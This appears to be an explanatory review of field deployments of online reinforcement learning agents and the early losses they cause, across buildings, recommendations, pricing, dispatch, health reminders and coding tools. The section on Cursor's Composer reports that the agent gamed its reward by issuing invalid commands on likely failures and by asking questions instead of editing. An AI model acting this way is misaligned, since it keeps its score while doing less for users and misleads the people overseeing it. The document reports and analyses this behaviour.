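The Gnu-RL agent starts with a simple physical model of how a room warms and cools, and learns from old records to imitate the existing controller. In June 2019 it controlled the airflow in a university conference room for three weeks. It could choose only airflows within the range that the old controller used, so a mistake meant some discomfort or wasted cooling. At first it cooled the room too much before meetings. In the second week it cooled the room too little, but by the end it held the temperature reasonably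 well.

Over the whole trial, the room needed 16.7% less cooling than under the old controller, after adjusting for the weather. The typical temperature error also fell, from about 2.5 °F to 1 °F. Chen and colleagues compared the trial with records from the same month in two earlier years and did not break the saving down by week. The agent's accuracy at imitating the old controller on recorded data had not indicated that it would overshoot.

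Google announced in 2016 that AI had cut the cooling bill of its data centres by 40%, but four years later Chen and colleagues still knew of no technical publication behind that figure. A later project is much better documented. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the data-centre algorithm to two other sites, a university campus and a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the agent set 12 controls on the machines that supply cold water for air conditioning. It chose them as follows:

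1. It generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied 59 fixed rules.
2. It discarded those that it predicted would break any of 24 limits on later measurements, such as water temperatures, with an allowance for its own uncertainty.
3. From the rest, it usually took the one with the lowest pessimistic estimate of energy use. Occasionally it explored, favouring settings that might save a lot but whose effect was uncertain.
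4. The building's own control system checked the choice and could change it.

The agent needed to explore because the old controller's records contained so little variety. That controller followed fixed rules and left many settings unchanged, so neural networks trained on its data tended to ignore the settings altogether. The agent then collected only about 300 new data points a day, but the building's managers expected it to match the old controller within a few weeks.

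In 2021 the agent and the old controller ran each site on alternate days for three months. The agent used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, although engineers had tuned the old controller before the test. The savings grew over time, which Luo and colleagues suggest could be due to more data, software fixes or cooler weather. They plot the running total for one site, but summarise each trial in a single number. They also left out the two hours after each change of controller so that one controller's effects would not count for or against the other, but this excludes any harm from the agent that the old controller repaired in those hours.

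In a more recent trial, in January and February 2025, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues let a modified version of Gnu-RL run the heat pump in an occupied Indiana house for a month (*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, 2025). All the earlier residential trials they could find lasted only 43 days in total. The agent never took an action just to learn from it, and a fixed rule kept it from setting the thermostat below 17 °C.

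The house became so cold that the occupants reported discomfort on the second day. The agent adapted within a day or two by giving comfort more weight, but two more reports followed in the middle of the trial. Compared with a constant thermostat setting in an earlier winter, the agent used 20.9% less energy at the same outdoor temperature (95% confidence interval: 2.6% to 38.4%).

Much of that saving came from keeping the house colder, so an operator who looked only at energy use would have mistaken a loss of comfort for an improvement. Indoor temperature averaged 18.3 °C, compared with 19.9 °C under the constant setting and the 19.5 °C that the occupants had asked for. When Mulayim and colleagues also adjusted for indoor temperature, the saving was 8.0%. A conventional controller that plans ahead with a model of the house saved 18.1% before that adjustment and 11.3% after it, and the two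 controllers did not differ significantly in either case.

The researchers estimate that setting up the agent in another house would take an engineer about six days, and that setting up the conventional controller would take about nine. One day of an engineer's time can cost more than \$1,000, which equals several years of savings in a typical home. So for a single house, installation would probably cost more than the agent's early mistakes.

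### Recommending videos

A recommendation system that shows only what it expects people to like learns little about anything else, and its users' clicks then seem to confirm its choices. A greedy agent in a bandit problem gets stuck in the same way. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested a remedy on a short-video platform with billions of users. They reserved some places in users' feeds for new and little-seen videos, and the normal system filled the rest. Once a video had received a set number of positive responses, it was no longer eligible for the reserved places and could appear only if the normal system selected it.

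An ordinary test, which gives exploration to one group of users and not to another, measures the benefit of exploration poorly. Both groups choose from the same videos, so when the first group discovers a good one, the second group gets it too. The first group sits through all the poor videos, but its advantage over the second group reflects only part of the benefit. A staged release to a small share of users has the same flaw, and it also generates too few views across the whole collection to change which videos succeed.

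Su and colleagues therefore divided the videos as well as the users. A group with 5% of the users, for example, explored only its own 5% of the videos. With exploration, 58.5% more videos received over 1,000 positive responses within a week. Over three months, 48% to 54% more videos passed the thresholds of 10,000, one million and 10 million responses. The gap between the exploring group and the control group widened during the experiment because creators in the exploring group produced more successful videos.

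Having a larger number of successful videos is useful only if it makes viewers more satisfied. To test this, the researchers hid a random subset of videos from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the drop was larger when more videos were hidden and grew as the experiment went on. The researchers infer that adding videos has the opposite effect, though they note that the benefit may level off. This part of the argument is weaker than the first because hiding established videos is not quite the same as adding newly discovered ones.

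The researchers acknowledge that exploration often reduces engagement in the short term. Their results for the reserved places cover the videos but not the lost engagement, so they don't give a break-even point. In a separate six-week test on 0.3% of traffic, a version of Thompson sampling ranked the videos. The number of satisfied daily users rose relative to the normal system, and positive responses to new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%. Exploration aimed at uncertain videos may therefore do viewers little harm, even before the whole platform benefits from the discoveries.

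### Hotels, taxis and warehouses

Companies can limit the damage an agent does by giving it only one part of a decision. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a 2015 trial at five budget hotels in Shanghai, where an agent chose the average discount on rooms and a conventional program decided how many rooms to sell through each channel. The agent used epsilon-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1, but a random choice could be only one step, or 10 percentage points, away from the discount it estimated to be best. Its initial estimates came from three months of past bookings.

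Revenue per available room rose by 11.8% compared with a weighted mix of other Shanghai hotels, and the gain grew during the trial. Charging guests different prices at the same time was not allowed, which ruled out an ordinary randomised test. The trial covered only five hotels, so the average is weak evidence of how the same agent might perform elsewhere.

DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, uses a learning system to estimate the value of having a driver in each part of a city. A standard matching method combines these estimates with the current orders and assigns drivers every two seconds. In a two-week test in five cities, DiDi switched between the learning system and the old one every three hours. Drivers' income was 1.3% higher on average under the learning system, but it was 2.0% higher in one of the larger cities and 0.7% lower in one of the smaller ones.

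Taking turns also makes the systems harder to compare. If one system sends a driver to the edge of the city, the driver is still there when the other takes over, which affects the second system's results. DiDi estimated a 5.3% gain in its main business measure from full deployment, compared with other cities. The survey treats gains of around one percent as reliably measured, partly because the old system was already good.

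In a trial on Tmall, Alibaba's online marketplace, a pricing agent looked good partly because its baseline, prices set by staff, was losing money. Starting in 2018, agents trained on past pricing decisions set real prices for thousands of products. In a clearance sale, profit per visitor on a rescaled measure was 0.16 for 500 luxury items priced by the agent and −0.04 for similar items priced by staff, who cut some prices below cost.

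Alibaba has since used an agent to restock all of Tmall's own warehouse products, more than 100,000 of them as of October 2025. The agent has to keep goods available to customers without tying up money in excess stock. Its network sets a target for total stock, and the system orders the difference between that target and what is already in the warehouse or on its way. Alibaba retrains the network about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data.

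A pilot in July 2024 reduced the time goods spent in stock by 9.5 days and the share of days out of stock by 0.83 percentage points. But the company had hand-picked the products, about a tenth of its international range. When it extended the system to all products in April 2025, time in stock fell by one day for international products and two for domestic ones, with no change in shortages. The choice of products probably explains part of the difference. The comparisons also differed, since the company judged the full release against a simulation of the old system.

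### Reminders to brush teeth

Even an agent that looks harmless needs close supervision in health care. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Oralytics, a phone app that works with a sensor-equipped toothbrush. Twice a day for 70 days, an agent decided whether to send each participant a message encouraging good brushing. One unnecessary message does little harm, but people who get too many may start to ignore them.

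Between September 2023 and July 2024, 79 people took part. Each person provided only 140 decisions to learn from, so the agent pooled everyone's data and used a form of Thompson sampling, which it updated once a week. It also kept the probability of sending a message within a fixed range, as *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) explains. This kept the agent learning and let researchers analyse the data afterwards, but it also meant sending some messages that the agent already predicted would be useless.

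The researchers could not repair the algorithm freely during the trial, because changes would have made it unclear what they had tested. They therefore fixed three fallback rules in advance:

- Each morning the agent prepared a schedule for the full 70 days. If a phone could not fetch the new schedule, it used the last one.
- If the system could not prepare a proper schedule, it decided each message by a coin flip.
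- If data were missing or damaged, the system stored them but did not learn from them.

All three rules were used. The service went down for two days in November, affecting 23 participants, and for two days in January, affecting 24. Smaller faults affected between one and five people. A separate error made seven participants' data unusable. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) reports that in another trial, MiWaves, the agent crashed or stopped responding three times and a simpler controller took over. If an update failed, the agent kept its last working policy.

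A coin flip is an unusual fallback because it is not a trusted baseline. It keeps the trial running and its data usable but does not protect participants from unhelpful messages.

Trella and colleagues also checked whether the agent had really learned anything. They reran it many times in simulated trials where messages had no effect in a given situation, and compared its estimates with those from the real trial. The agent had learned that an evening message helped people who had brushed poorly, received few messages and not opened the app the day before. It had also learned that a morning message was useless for some people who already brushed well. In a third situation, its estimate of the benefit rose steadily during the trial, but similar rises appeared in the simulations with no real effect, so the rise could have been chance.

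These tests show that the agent learned something, but they don't show that participants brushed better than they would have without it. The trial's main health analysis was separate, so they also don't show whether the agent ever did worse than a baseline.

### Code suggestions

Cursor, a program for writing code, learns from its users' reactions several times a day. Its Tab feature predicts the programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion to accept or ignore. A bad suggestion costs a moment's distraction, but Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If $p$ is the chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

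$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so the agent does best by staying silent whenever that chance is below 25%.

The method needs fresh data from the policy it is improving, so Cursor released each new version to users and collected their reactions, a cycle that took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. The number of accepted suggestions therefore rose by only about 1%, and the gain came almost entirely from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected. If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, for example, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and the number of rejected ones would fall from 70 to 49.

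In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Its mistakes can do more harm, since a user may have to find and undo a faulty change. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version every five hours. Before each release, it tests for serious losses in performance. In a randomised test, users kept 2.3% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3% faster.

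Live learning also taught Composer two ways to avoid bad scores without helping users. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the penalty. Later it learned to ask the user a question instead of making a risky edit, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. It made edits less and less often until engineers noticed and changed the reward.

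In both cases the agent maintained its reward while doing less for the user. A baseline shortfall calculated from that reward would not have shown the loss, just as the energy figures did not show that the house was cold. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks. More of an agent's mistakes may then reach users before it can learn from any of them.

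### Robots

A robot that fails can damage itself or the object it is handling, and somebody often has to reset the task. In some training methods, a person takes the controls when an attempt is going wrong, and the robot learns from the correction. This avoids some failures, but success rates during training include the person's help, so a fair test has to run the robot without it.

The robot results described earlier come from laboratories rather than everyday use. Zhou and colleagues' arm, for example, learned one task in under 20 minutes, which gives little idea of how a robot would perform over months in a factory or a home.

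### The cases side by side

The table gives the year of each trial where it is known, and otherwise the year of publication.

| System | Cost of a bad action | Main limits | Early result | Later result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel discounts, 2015 | Lost revenue | Small random steps | Smaller gain than later | 11.8% more revenue per available room | Mix of other hotels |
| Conference room, 2019 | Discomfort, wasted cooling | Old airflow range | Too much cooling, then too little | 16.7% less cooling | Same month in earlier years |
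| Two cooling plants, 2021 | Wasted energy, discomfort | Fixed rules and predicted limits | No separate figure | 9% and 13% less energy | Old controller on alternate days |
| Taxi dispatch, 2022 | Lost income, longer waits | Standard matching method | No separate figure | 1.3% more driver income | Old system in three-hour turns |
| Video platform, 2023 | Unwanted video | Reserved places | Engagement loss, size not given | About 50% more very successful videos | Separate users and videos |
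| Brushing messages, 2023–24 | Unwanted message | Fixed probability range, fallback rules | No separate figure | Learned when some messages help | Simulations with no effect |
| Robot arm, 2024 | Failed attempt | Warm-up without updates | 13 of 20 positions | 20 of 20 positions | Its own pretrained policy |
| Restocking, 2024–25 | Shortages, excess stock | Standard ordering formula | Large gain on chosen products | 1 to 2 days less stock | Simulation of old system |
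| House heating, 2025 | Cold rooms | 17 °C minimum | Complaint on second day | 20.9% less energy, colder house | Constant setting, earlier winter |
| Code suggestions, 2025 | Distraction | Penalty for rejected suggestions | No separate figure | 28% higher acceptance rate | Previous model |
| Coding agent, 2026 | Faulty code | Tests before each release | No separate figure | 2.3% more edits kept | Randomised test |

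The percentages measure different things, so they cannot be ranked. A 1.3% rise in income across five cities may be worth far more than a 16.7% cut in the cooling of one room. None of these operators describes using a loss budget with a proven guarantee. They relied on simpler protections, such as a narrow role for the agent, hard limits, tests before release and a way to keep operating when the agent failed.

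### Why the early losses are hard to see

Most of these agents had already learned from records, demonstrations or an existing controller, so their losses on the first live day do not show how much they would have lost by learning from nothing. The 47.5 years that one agent took to match an ordinary controller were all in simulation.

Some published comparisons also start after the learning is over. Cursor compared a finished Tab model with the previous one, which shows that the update was worth keeping but not how the versions in between performed. For Composer, the company describes tests that can stop a bad version, but it doesn't say how many versions failed them or how many poor ones passed.

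Rules for cleaning data can hide further losses. Mulayim and colleagues kept only days on which a controller had run for at least 20 hours without communication problems, which left 23 days for the learning agent. Five technical failures had put the agent out of action for about seven days in total. Leaving those days out gives a better estimate of how well the agent controls the heating, but the occupants and engineers still had to deal with the failures.

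Even a complete report might not settle the question, because the early period is short and field data are noisy. The energy saving in the house, measured over 23 days, has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. For the first five days alone, the margin would be about 38 points if most of the uncertainty comes from the agent's own days. An agent that wasted 20% of the energy in its first week could look the same as one that saved 10%.

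The largest gap in the evidence is probably the deployments that were never published. Every deployment in the table that had a baseline ended ahead of it on the main measure. A company that switches off a disappointing agent after a week has little reason to write a paper about it, and may not want customers or competitors to know. DiDi's loss in one city is visible only because the results are broken down by city.

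To see how far this could distort the picture, suppose half of all deployments gain 5% and half lose 5%, so the true average is zero. If companies publish 80% of the successes and 10% of the failures, readers see eight successes for every failure and an average gain of 3.9%. Nobody can correct the published average, because the real publication rates are unknown. The cases above are also not enough to calculate a typical early loss, because none of them gives the loss's depth, total size and break-even point together.
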